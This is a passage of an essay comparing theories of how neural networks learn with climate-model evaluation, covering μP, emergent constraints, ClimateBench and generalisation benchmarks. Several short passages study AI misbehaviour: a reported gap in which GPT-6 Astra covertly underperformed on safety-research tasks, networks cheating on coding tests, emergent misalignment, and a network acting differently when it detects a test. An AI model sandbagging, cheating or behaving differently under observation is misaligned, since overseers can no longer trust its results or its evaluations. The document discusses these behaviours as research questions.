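No single learning rate suits both layers. The term u·u is about n, so the output grows with the width, and going from 256 neurons to 8,192 makes this term 32 times larger. A learning rate of 1/n would prevent this growth, but v·v is only about 1, so its contribution would shrink to θ/n and the first layer would barely learn.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the feature-learning parametrization in which every layer learns as fast as it can without becoming unstable. In this example, the entries of v start at about 1/n, and the learning rates are 1/n for v and n for u. The two middle terms become (θ/n) u·u and θn v·v, which are both about θ at any large width. A step therefore has nearly the same effect in a wide network as in a very wide one. As width grows, the curve of final loss against overall learning rate settles into a fixed shape,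 so the best learning rate stops changing.

The experiments mostly agreed. In image networks with widths from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard scaling and stayed stable under μP. The researchers then tuned a language network with 40 million weights and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large network, which reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison was imperfect because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, as well as less precise arithmetic. Copying settings under μP also worked for BERT-large, a language network with 350 million weights, giving a loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for an established set of settings. Copying settings without μP made training diverge. Settings that prevent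 overfitting, such as weight decay, did not carry over well because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

*Tensor Programs V* also describes a puzzle about why its method works. The small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate has settled, but its performance must still improve with width, or there would be no reason to train the large network. The theory of infinite width doesn't explain why the best learning rate settles so much sooner than performance. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer as the convergence of the best learning rate to a positive constant as the width grows, and notes that earlier work had given only heuristic arguments for it in networks with several layers. Convergence alone doesn't make transfer useful in practice, because the best rate could settle only at widths too large to train. Simon and colleagues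 cite recent evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings.

Transfer is nevertheless weaker support for the whole theory than it first appears. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls the step from stable changes in the activations to a stable learning rate "ultimately a heuristic without guarantees". It also cites work from 2024 in which the standard scaling, with a separate learning rate for each layer, matched or outperformed μP without μP's special treatment of the output layer and attention. The experiments strongly support adjusting each layer's learning rate to the width, but they don't show that the rest of μP is necessary.

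### How far the unification reaches

*Quick paper review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds a stronger case for some theory than for a broad or useful one. The reviewer thinks learning mechanics has mostly explained facts researchers already knew. Hyperparameter scaling is the main exception, and people could have found it by experiment or with a toy calculation like the one above. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language networks. In the Imbue interview, Simon says that developers used the μP technique a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it now shapes how people think about scaling up. The reviewer has since given the infinite-width work more credit for making predictions that have held up in practice.

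The reviewer's other objection matters more for alignment. Learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues would answer that this task belongs to interpretability, just as anatomy belongs to biology rather than physics. But learning mechanics doesn't yet constrain interpretability as firmly as physics constrains biology. Physics rules out an animal that creates energy, whatever the anatomical evidence, whereas learning mechanics doesn't yet rule out the search, heuristics or persona account of any large network. For now, these accounts are compatible with it mainly because it implies little about them.

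A commenter on *Quick paper review* drew a different lesson from the gap between theory and large language networks, which is that the field lacks a theory of data. A network can generalise only if its training data and its later tasks share some structure, and nobody has a good general description of that structure. The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want a theory of the data as well as a theory of the learner.

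Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework yet reliably predicts the exponents of scaling laws in advance for realistic networks. If loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the size of the network, then ten times the size cuts the loss by 21% when α is 0.1 and by 37% when α is 0.2. Researchers have attributed the value of α to the dimension of the data, to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, and to power laws in the tasks themselves. Architecture and the training method may matter as well. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who is sympathetic to the programme, argues that predicting α would be impressive because this single number reflects the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that got it right would probably have the right concepts. Several causes could contribute to α, but two theories are rivals if each gives a different cause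 as the one that determines it. Researchers could test them against each other by changing the dimension of the data and leaving the frequencies of the tasks alone, or the reverse.

### A hierarchy instead of an ensemble

Climate scientists also have models that are not substitutes for one another, which they arrange in a hierarchy from simple to comprehensive. The simplest, such as the energy budget described earlier, treat the planet as a single point. Others represent one column of air. Models of intermediate complexity leave out detail so that they can simulate thousands of years, and the comprehensive models of CMIP are at the top.

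The levels help explain one another. In *Learning Without Representation*, the philosophers Târziu and Trpin describe how climate scientists check the results of comprehensive models against what they have learned from simpler ones. The energy budget, for example, is too crude to project rainfall, but researchers use it to work out why two comprehensive models disagree about warming.

Theories of networks would fit such a hierarchy naturally. Linear networks and the kernel limit would be at the bottom, followed by networks with one nonlinear layer, small transformers that do arithmetic, and finally large language networks. Researchers could then follow one phenomenon upwards, such as the staged learning of a linear network, by adding a nonlinear layer and then attention. If the stages disappeared after one addition, that addition would be the likely cause. Neighbouring levels would need to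 share at least one measurable quantity, but the top and bottom could have entirely different outputs. A hierarchy therefore suits the view of Simon and colleagues better than an ensemble does.

It can't replace the ensemble, though, because with only one theory at each level, there is no spread to show how uncertain the answer is. Climate scientists use both arrangements and have dozens of competing models at the top level. Târziu and Trpin stress that these models really are inconsistent. Some calculate the vertical acceleration of air in full, while others assume that pressure and gravity always balance. Scientists use both types for the same purposes, so they can't explain away the conflict by assigning each type a different purpose.

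Târziu and Trpin conclude that climate models are better understood as informed guesses than as representations of the climate. They imagine mapmakers who can't see the land they are mapping. Three maps all imply that a journey takes a month, one because the distance is long, one because of a mountain range and one because of a river. The maps are equally useful to a traveller who only wants to know the travel time, but one who wants to shorten the journey needs to know whether to bring climbing gear or a boat. Developers of AI systems are usually like the second traveller, because the search and persona accounts call for different safeguards even where they predict the same behaviour.

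### Theories with different outputs

The analogy with climate science is weakest on outputs, because theories of networks have no counterpart to CMIP's list of standard variables. The table below compares six theories on six things researchers can measure. A dash means the theory implies no definite answer without further assumptions. The entries on interventions and new situations are inferences from how each theory describes a network, not published predictions.

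| Theory | Loss curve | Best learning rate | Timing of transitions | Internal features | Effect of an intervention | Behaviour in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | Needs more data | Does not transfer usefully across widths | – | Stay as they started | – | Depends on a fixed measure of similarity to the training data |
| Feature-learning limit | Needs less data if the task has simple structure | Same at all large widths | Depends on the size of the starting weights | Change to fit the data | – | – |
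| Singular learning theory | Drops when a better-fitting solution takes over | – | Depends on the number of examples and on λ | – | – | Simple solutions win while data are scarce |
| Linear features and circuits | – | – | – | Directions, few of them active at once | Changing one circuit affects one task | – |
| Explicit search | – | – | – | Include an objective | Changing the objective redirects many actions | Skilled pursuit of the objective |
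| Persona | – | – | – | Include a character | Changing the character shifts many traits | Acts in character |
| **Clearest conflict** | Kernel and feature-learning | None for the same scaling | Feature-learning and singular learning theory | Kernel and feature-learning | Search and persona | Search and persona |

Nearly half of the cells are empty and no theory has an entry in every column, so an average across all six would be meaningless. The theories are not all complementary either, because five of the six columns contain at least two theories that can disagree about the same network.

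The feature-learning theories and singular learning theory can both explain why a network suddenly starts to use a new solution, so it is easy to miss that they disagree about the timing. In the linear network described earlier, a pattern of strength 1 is half-learned at time 2.3 if its learned strength starts at 0.01, and at time 4.6 if it starts at 0.0001. In singular learning theory, a solution's score depends on the number of examples, its loss and its complexity, but not on the starting weights. Researchers could test this difference by training networks on identical data from starting weights of different sizes. If the transition moved as it does in the linear network, its timing would depend on the starting weights, which the score does not include.

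Supporters of singular learning theory could fairly object that their score gives the number of examples, not training steps, at which one solution becomes more probable than another. To make the test fair, they would first have to specify how steps relate to examples. Much of the work of an intercomparison would be filling gaps like this one with openly stated assumptions.

The search and persona accounts need similar work before anyone can test them against each other. Suppose researchers find activations that seem to represent a goal, such as finishing a coding task, and replace them with those for a different goal. If the search account is right, the network should plan competently for the new goal in very different situations. If the persona account is right, the change should have the most effect when the new goal suits the network's character, and a network with a helpful character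 might resist a cruel goal. Before seeing the results, proponents of the search account would have to define "competently", and proponents of the persona account would have to define which goals suit the character.

A sensible intercomparison would therefore compare the theories one column at a time, using a hierarchy to connect the columns where possible. This is more modest than CMIP. The columns on interventions and new situations are the most relevant to alignment, but they are also where the theories are least mathematical.

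### When several explanations fit

Even when two theories address the same network, experiments may not be able to tell them apart. A very small network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates the problem. It should answer yes if exactly one input is 1. Its first hidden neuron holds the sum of the inputs. Its second holds 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if the first value minus twice the second is positive.

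One explanation is that the network counts the ones and takes away two if both inputs are on. Another is that it checks two conditions, "at least one" and "both", and answers yes if only the first is true. Both explanations give the right answer for all four possible inputs. They also fit the results of interventions. If an experimenter gives the network two ones but sets the second neuron to 0, the network answers yes, as both imply. Interventions do rule out some other explanations, such as the idea that the first neuron alone decides the answer by checking whether the sum is odd. If that were true, changing the second neuron would have no effect, but it does.

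The two surviving explanations make different predictions only when activations are outside their normal range. If the experimenter forces the first neuron to 3 and the second to 1, the network outputs yes. The counting explanation predicts this, since 3 − 2 is positive, while the two-condition explanation predicts no. No pair of zeros and ones can produce a 3, so a researcher who used only activations from ordinary inputs could not tell which explanation was right.

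In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions, which let them list every candidate explanation instead of searching for one good one. They tried the two usual strategies in interpretability: finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and looking for activations that carry it out. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

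It isn't clear how much of this carries over to large networks. A richer task rules out more explanations, but a larger network has more parts in which to find possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if researchers only want to predict and control a network. That is true as long as the surviving explanations agree about the cases of interest. In the example above, they disagree on inputs that are new to the network, which are the cases alignment researchers care about most.

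Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem with causal abstraction. To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Most studies assume that this map is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, language networks with random weights, which can't identify the indirect object of a sentence, matched an algorithm for that task with 100% accuracy under intervention when the maps were flexible enough.

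If every input leaves a different pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can recognise the input from the pattern and look up whatever value the algorithm should have. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The causal test is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the map, usually by assuming that features are linear. A successful test that relies on this assumption can't settle the dispute between the theory of linear features and the view that the network stores the information in a more complicated form.

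Comparisons between networks have a similar weakness. The fifth line of evidence for a single theory is that different networks develop similar representations. But Simon and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues which found that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose one network places three words at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. A measure based on nearest neighbours would count the two as identical, because each word has the same nearest neighbour in both. A measure based on distances would not, because the third word is much further from the others in the first network. The right measure depends on the purpose. Checking whether both networks group related words together requires the first, while copying a probe from one network to the other may require the second.

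Researchers can settle such disputes more easily by choosing the measure and the permitted complexity of the map before running the experiment. They can also repeat the analysis on an untrained network of the same design. If an explanation fits the untrained network as well as the trained one, its fit is no evidence about what the network learned.

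## Whether success on today's networks carries over to stronger ones

A theory can pass every test on today's networks and still fail on stronger ones. Alignment researchers most want to predict systems more capable than any they can study now, just as climate scientists want to predict a climate warmer than any that instruments have recorded. Holding back some data for testing only partly solves this problem, because the held-back data usually come from the same conditions as the rest. A curve fitted to temperatures from odd-numbered years might predict the even-numbered years very well and still be badly wrong about 2100.

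### How past climate projections turned out

The most direct check is to wait and compare predictions with what happens. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with temperatures observed after publication, through 2017. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observations included zero. Ten of the 17 met this standard, while four projected too much warming and three too little.

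A projection can fail because the climate model is wrong or because the modellers guessed wrong about future emissions. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the increase in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of CO2. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues overestimated the warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from assuming too much forcing, particularly from methane and halocarbons. But the scenario's warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

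Each projection also received a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both measures, so the typical error was roughly 31% of the error from predicting no change.

A climate projection could score well even when its physics was flawed. One from 1970 scored 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Like several other models of its decade, it left out the time the oceans take to warm up, so it projected too much warming for a given forcing. It also left out every influence except CO2, so its forcing was too low, and the two errors largely cancelled.

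The record is still strong evidence for the basic physics of global warming. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so the modellers could not have just extended a trend. But Hausfather and colleagues tested only global temperature, and the models were obsolete by the time anyone could score them. A fair test of an old theory of networks would need the same correction for inputs. If theorists predicted a network's loss assuming a certain amount of data, and the developers used twice as much, the theorists should recalculate the prediction with the real amount before anyone scores it.

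### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists also look for present-day measurements that can help predict future change. *Emergent constraints on the large scale atmospheric circulation and regional hydroclimate* defines an emergent constraint as a statistical relationship, across an ensemble of models, between something measurable in today's climate and some aspect of future change. If the relationship is reliable, scientists can measure the present quantity in the real world and use it to estimate the future one.

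The best example concerns melting snow, which exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight and warms further. In *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, Hall and Qu (2006) found that 17 climate models differed by a factor of three in how much the land's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, would fall for each degree of long-term warming. Northern snow also melts every spring, so for each model they divided the drop in albedo between April and May by the rise in temperature, and compared this with the same ratio for warming from the twentieth century to the twenty-second. Differences between the models in the spring ratio accounted for 92% of the differences in the long-term ratio, and the two ratios were nearly equal.

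Satellites had already recorded almost 20 springs. Three models came very close to the observed ratio, eleven had a weaker effect and three a stronger one. Hall and Qu warned that the satellites measured albedo at only one wavelength, so the real uncertainty was somewhat larger than their error bar. Their physical explanation for the relationship was that snow adjusts to temperature so quickly that it responds much the same way to a warm month and a warm century.

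The relationship also held in models that nobody had used to find it. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found that it was as strong as before in the sixth phase of CMIP, and that a similar relationship for sea ice was only slightly weaker. The models still disagreed roughly as much as earlier ones because a few simulated snow cover and albedo poorly, so discovering a constraint doesn't necessarily lead modelling centres to fix the errors it reveals.

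Constraints on climate sensitivity have done much worse. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, retested 11 published constraints on the newer models. The table gives the share of the differences in sensitivity between models that each of five constraints explained.

| Present-day quantity | Fifth phase | Sixth phase |
|---|---|---|
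| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with the southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Response of tropical low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Variability of global temperature from year to year | 31% | 1% |
| Error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | Under 1% |
| Seasonal response of low ocean clouds to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

Ten of the 11 relationships became weaker, and the resulting ranges for climate sensitivity widened by 51% on average. Eight had been statistically significant in the fifth phase, but only five were in the sixth. One changed direction. The exception, in the last row, depends on which models are included. It was originally based on a smaller set of fifth-phase models. On 15 of those models it explained 38% of the differences, but only 5% when Schlund and colleagues added 11 more.

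Some of the original relationships may have been coincidences. Climate models produce many quantities, and a search through 1,000 irrelevant ones would turn up about 50 that pass the usual 5% test by chance. Peter Caldwell and colleagues had already examined 19 proposed constraints on sensitivity and considered only four credible.

Another reason Schlund and colleagues give is that different clouds matter in the newer models. In the fifth phase, models disagreed about sensitivity mostly because of low clouds over subtropical oceans, so a measurement of those clouds could predict a model's sensitivity. In the newer models, clouds over the Southern Ocean matter more, and many of the old measurements contain little information about them. The snow constraint links a process in spring to the same process over a century, whereas climate sensitivity results from many processes, and the main source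 of disagreement can change from one to another. Simpson (2021) requires a plausible mechanism, evidence that it operates in the models, and a test on another ensemble or in dedicated experiments, but even a constraint with the right mechanism can stop working if a new process becomes important.

### ClimateBench v2

In October 2026, more than 30 climate scientists and AI researchers published *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a common set of tests for whether a climate model's success carries over to new conditions. It focuses narrowly on how regional temperature and rainfall in 2050 will differ from the 1995–2014 average under a plausible path of emissions. By 2050, differences between models are the largest source of uncertainty for many variables and regions, but the slow adjustment of the deep ocean still matters little. The tests apply to physical models,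 models that learn the climate from data, and hybrids of the two.

| Tier | What the researchers test | How they use the result |
|---|---|---|
| I | Whether the model obeys basic physics and responds sensibly to CO2 | Pass or fail |
| II | Whether it reproduces the observed climate, mainly since 2015 | A separate score for each variable |
| III | Whether it can simulate ancient climates or, for models that learn from data, predict another model's future | Further separate scores |

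In Tier I, the energy entering the planet must match the energy leaving it to within 0.5 watts per square metre in a control run, and global rainfall must match evaporation to within 0.05 millimetres a day. When CO2 quadruples, land must warm more than the ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average. Climate sensitivity only has to lie between 1 and 7°C, since the purpose is to exclude broken models. Human-made aerosols must cool the planet by a realistic amount, so that a model can't match past warming by combining a wrong aerosol effect with a wrong response to greenhouse gases. If a model doesn't represent something, such as winds, the researchers mark the relevant test as not applicable.

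Not all existing models pass. Watson-Parris and colleagues could examine 60 models from CMIP's sixth phase, but only seven had the output for every required test. Many of the failures reflect known faults in the models, while others may have occurred because a threshold is too strict.

Tier II depends on lucky timing. The historical runs of CMIP's sixth phase end in 2014, and modellers built and tuned that generation of models with earlier observations. Nearly a third of all warming to date has happened since then, and the models are still in use. Developers of models that learn from data must also end their training data at 2014 and declare what data they used.

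Each model must supply at least three runs, and preferably ten, because a single run includes random weather. The score for M runs with values x₁ to x_M and an observation y is

(1/M) Σ |x_m − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ_{m≠n} |x_m − x_n|

The first term is the average distance between the runs and the observation. The second is half the average distance between the runs, so a realistic spread improves the score, and lower scores are better. Suppose the observed warming is 0.5°C. Three runs that all give 0.7°C score 0.2. Three runs that give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9°C have the same average but score 0.07, because their spread includes the observed value.

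Watson-Parris and colleagues convert this into a skill score, where the median model of the sixth phase scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. For global temperature, 24 existing models scored between −2.6 and +0.7. Three of them, CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G, warmed too fast, and all three have climate sensitivities of about 4.5°C or more in Schlund's list. Predicting no warming scored between −1.5 and −1.8. A simple method that multiplies a forecast of global temperature by a fixed regional pattern scored between 0.3 and 0.4, better than the median full climate model.

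Other variables gave different results. The models scored almost the same on global rainfall. All of them underestimated the recent growth in the planet's energy imbalance by about half, a shared error that no weighting of these models could remove. NorESM2-LM did best on changes over time, but NorESM2-MM and CESM2 did best on geographical patterns, so the researchers don't combine the scores into an overall ranking.

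Some apparent model errors may also come from the inputs. The standard forcing files leave out both the 2020 reduction in sulphur from ships' fuel and the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga eruption added to the stratosphere in 2022. If these affected the observed climate, a correct model would score worse than it should.

For Tier III, the most important ancient climate is the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when the world was 5 to 7°C colder and CO2 was around 190 parts per million. A model that is too sensitive simulates an ice age that is too cold. Two optional tests cover a slightly warmer period 127,000 years ago and a period 6,000 years ago when the Sahara was much wetter. Climate models have consistently underestimated that extra rain. For models that learn from data, there is also a perfect-model test, which trains them on another model's simulated past and checks how well they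 predict its future.

### What a decade of new data can settle

Watson-Parris and colleagues also estimated how much we can learn about 2050 from the decade after 2014. The earlier record alone can't separate the strength of the climate's response from the strength of aerosol cooling. In an invented example, greenhouse gases add 3 watts per square metre. The total warming is 1°C if aerosols take away 1 watt and each remaining watt causes 0.5°C, but also if aerosols take away 1.75 watts and each remaining watt causes 0.8°C. If greenhouse gases then add another 0.5 watts while aerosols stay the same, the totals become 1.25°C and 1.4°C, so new observations can help tell the two cases apart.

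In one test, researchers used a simulation by NorESM2-LM in place of the real Earth. They fitted a simple climate model to it, treating only the climate sensitivity and the strength of aerosol cooling as unknown. With data up to 2014, the estimates of warming by 2050 still spanned almost a degree. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 moved the estimate to the correct value and cut the variance by 42 to 54%, depending on which of three simulations they used. This reduced the typical error by about a quarter to a third. Nearly all the information came from the decade's average temperature rather than the trend within it.

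Watson-Parris and colleagues call these figures illustrative. They used only one model as the truth, left out most uncertainties, and treated related measurements as independent, which probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

Watson-Parris and colleagues also warn against ranking models by the observed level of warming, because it is a single number that depends partly on luck. Suppose the true long-term warming is 1.05°C, one model predicts 1.0°C and another 1.2°C, and natural fluctuations typically move the observed value by 0.15°C. The worse model will come closer to the observation about 37% of the time. But a model that predicts 1.6°C is almost certainly wrong, since the observation would match it only if natural fluctuations moved it by more than three and a half times the typical amount. They therefore use the warming level only to falsify models, by flagging those inconsistent with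 it. They regard the idea that models with good scores since 2015 will also predict 2050 well as a hypothesis that later observations will test.

### Theories of networks at larger sizes

Nobody appears to have collected old predictions about neural networks and scored them against later networks, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate models. The evidence is scattered and is strongest for quantities that have little to do with safety.

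Learning rates are one of the clearest examples of success carrying over to larger networks. Under μP, settings tuned on a small network worked on one about 170 times larger, although the best weight decay carried over less well.

Developers can also predict a network's loss from networks trained with far less computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, using networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using networks trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

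Small errors in a scaling law grow as it is extrapolated further. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, but a researcher estimates the exponent as −0.06. The predicted value of this part is about 2% too low after a tenfold increase in computing power and about 9% too low after a 10,000-fold increase.

One widely used extrapolation went wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on more than four times as much text as Gopher, which had 280 billion weights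 and used a similar amount of computing power. Chinchilla did better on most tasks. Hoffmann's group attributed the earlier result partly to Kaplan's group not adjusting the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

Without a theory that predicts their exponents, these scaling laws are like emergent constraints with no known mechanism, and nobody can say in advance where they will stop working. Even an accurate prediction of loss is not enough to predict much of a network's behaviour. On a task that required judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, larger networks had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

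There is less evidence about interpretability. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Tom Lieberum and colleagues (2023) applied the field's usual methods to Chinchilla, which has almost 600 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. The methods still worked, and the researchers used them to identify a small group of components that choose the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They proposed that some of these components track an answer's position in the list. That explanation worked reasonably well for the usual letters but only partly for random letters.

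Some unwanted behaviour appears in networks of many sizes, so researchers can study it in small, inexpensive ones. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in networks from three families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a gap in GPT-6 Astra that was essentially absent in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

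A theory may also succeed on large networks and fail on small ones. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to have explicit limits, as theories in physics do. They expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of realistic ones. If they are right, a failure on modular arithmetic would not count heavily against the theory. But theorists would have to state such limits in advance, as with the explanations of grokking.

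### Known physics and frequent new tests

Climate scientists can use physics to justify some of their confidence about 2050. Energy will be conserved then, as it was in the last ice age, and CO2 will trap heat for the same reasons it does now. The formulas for clouds are less certain because modellers fitted them to the present climate. Scientists therefore know roughly which parts of a projection have stronger support from physics.

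Researchers have an even more exact description of how networks learn, but it rules out very little about their behaviour, since the same update rule could produce an honest assistant or a deceptive one. Unlike the laws that govern the atmosphere, the architecture and training method can also change between networks, and a theory that depended on the old architecture or method may no longer apply.

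Theories of networks can be tested on new data sooner than climate models can. Climate scientists waited ten years for the data that ClimateBench reserves, whereas AI companies release new networks every few months. Theorists could record predictions about the next network while they have access only to its predecessors. Suppose a theory's supporters predict that the next network will cheat on fewer than 1% of a set of tasks, and it cheats on 12 out of 200. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 12 or more would be about one in a million. The theory would have failed on that point within months, provided that its supporters had specified the tasks and the developer had disclosed how it trained the network.

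As with global warming, a single result of this kind can falsify a theory much more easily than it can rank the theories that survive. Researchers can collect many results, but successive networks from one company share data, methods and staff, so ten releases provide fewer than ten independent tests. Each release also differs from the last in several ways at once. A new network may have more weights, different data and a longer stage of training by trial and error, so researchers can't tell from a failed prediction which change caused the failure. Those with enough computing power could find out by changing one thing at a time in smaller networks.

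They could also look for emergent constraints. For example, they could train 50 networks of various sizes, measure how often each one cheats on short coding tests, and check whether that rate predicts how often it cheats on projects that take days. The snow example suggests the prediction is most likely to hold if the same process causes both kinds of cheating. If long projects give a network reasons to cheat that short tests do not, the relationship could fail, as the cloud constraints did. Researchers should therefore examine what happens inside the networks during both kinds of task, then repeat the comparison on the next generation of networks.

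Networks trained under deliberately extreme conditions could be used to test theories, as ancient climates are used to test climate models. A researcher might reward a network heavily for hiding its mistakes and see which theories correctly predict its behaviour on other tasks. Researchers can design as many of these cases as their resources allow, while climate scientists have only the past climates that left usable traces in sediments and fossils.

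A capable network might recognise any of these tests and behave differently, a problem climate science doesn't have because the atmosphere behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. A theory that predicts good behaviour could therefore succeed on one generation after another, then fail as soon as a network can tell a test from real use. More tests of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong theory. Researchers who expect such a change could specify beforehand which abilities it would require, then measure them separately in each new network.

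## Whether shared benchmarks can discipline the theories

Researchers can test a theory on new networks only if they agree on how to score its predictions. A benchmark settles this in advance with a fixed public set of tasks, data and scoring rules. Since 2019, learning theorists have had something like a benchmark for one question, how well a trained network will do on examples it has not seen. It is the closest they have come to a model intercomparison. Interpretability researchers have built several benchmarks, mostly to compare tools.

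### Forty measures of generalisation

A network's generalisation gap is its error on new examples minus its error on its training examples. Many theories of generalisation imply that some number calculated from the trained network and its training data should be lower when the gap is smaller. Researchers call such a number a complexity measure. One example is the number of weights. Another is sharpness, which here means how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

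Theorists used to test a new measure on a few networks of their own choosing. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared about 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main analysis covered 2,187 networks that classify small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, one for each combination of three values for seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They stopped training every network at about the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap.

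To score a measure, they took every pair of networks and checked whether the measure put the two in the same order as the gap did:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect measure scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a measure that orders every pair backwards scores −1. A score of 0.4 means the measure ordered 70% of the pairs correctly.

A measure can do well on this score for the wrong reason. The deeper networks in the collection generalised better, so a measure that detected only depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would have a τ of 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure would get just 0.11 on this second score.

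| Measure | How researchers calculate it | τ over all pairs | Average over the seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Count them | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | Mainly by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | Multiply the weights along each route from input to output, then combine the routes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Scaled sharpness | Shift each weight in proportion to its size and see how far the loss rises | 0.48 | 0.52 |
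| Noisy answer, for comparison | Take the true gap and add a random error of about 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. The experiment therefore refuted the idea that a lower spectral bound goes with better generalisation among networks like these. It did not contradict the theorem behind the bound, which sets an upper limit on the gap, because a limit can be true and still be far too high to be useful. Scaled sharpness did best, and on the second score it did slightly better than the true gap with noise added.

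### Failures hidden by averages

A simpler version of sharpness, which ignores the size of each weight, averaged 0.40 over the seven settings. It scored 0.72 when the researchers varied the learning rate but −0.36 when they varied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. A developer who relied on the average would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about dropout.

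Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to averaging for this reason in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They trained new networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and considered one change at a time, such as going from three layers to four. For each change, they recorded how often a measure was wrong about whether generalization would improve or worsen, and they scored the measure by its highest error rate. A measure that is always right about nine of ten changes and always wrong about the other has an average error of 10% but a worst error of 100%.

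They tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one change. They also set aside changes whose effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, which left 328 of 4,000 possible changes in width. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise, so some of their scores for width may have reflected chance.

The worst-case score can't rank the measures, because all 24 got the worst possible result. Some of the failures came from tiny networks, with two layers of eight neurons. The method is more useful for finding where a theory fails. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. One measure based on sharpness worked well when networks went from three layers to four but failed when they went from four to five, and almost all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10. A theorist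 can investigate a failure that specific, or state that the theory does not cover such cases.

### A competition and its winners

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, turned the exercise into a public contest at a large machine-learning conference. Entrants wrote code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. The organisers ran the code on their own networks and decided the result using four tasks that the entrants never saw.

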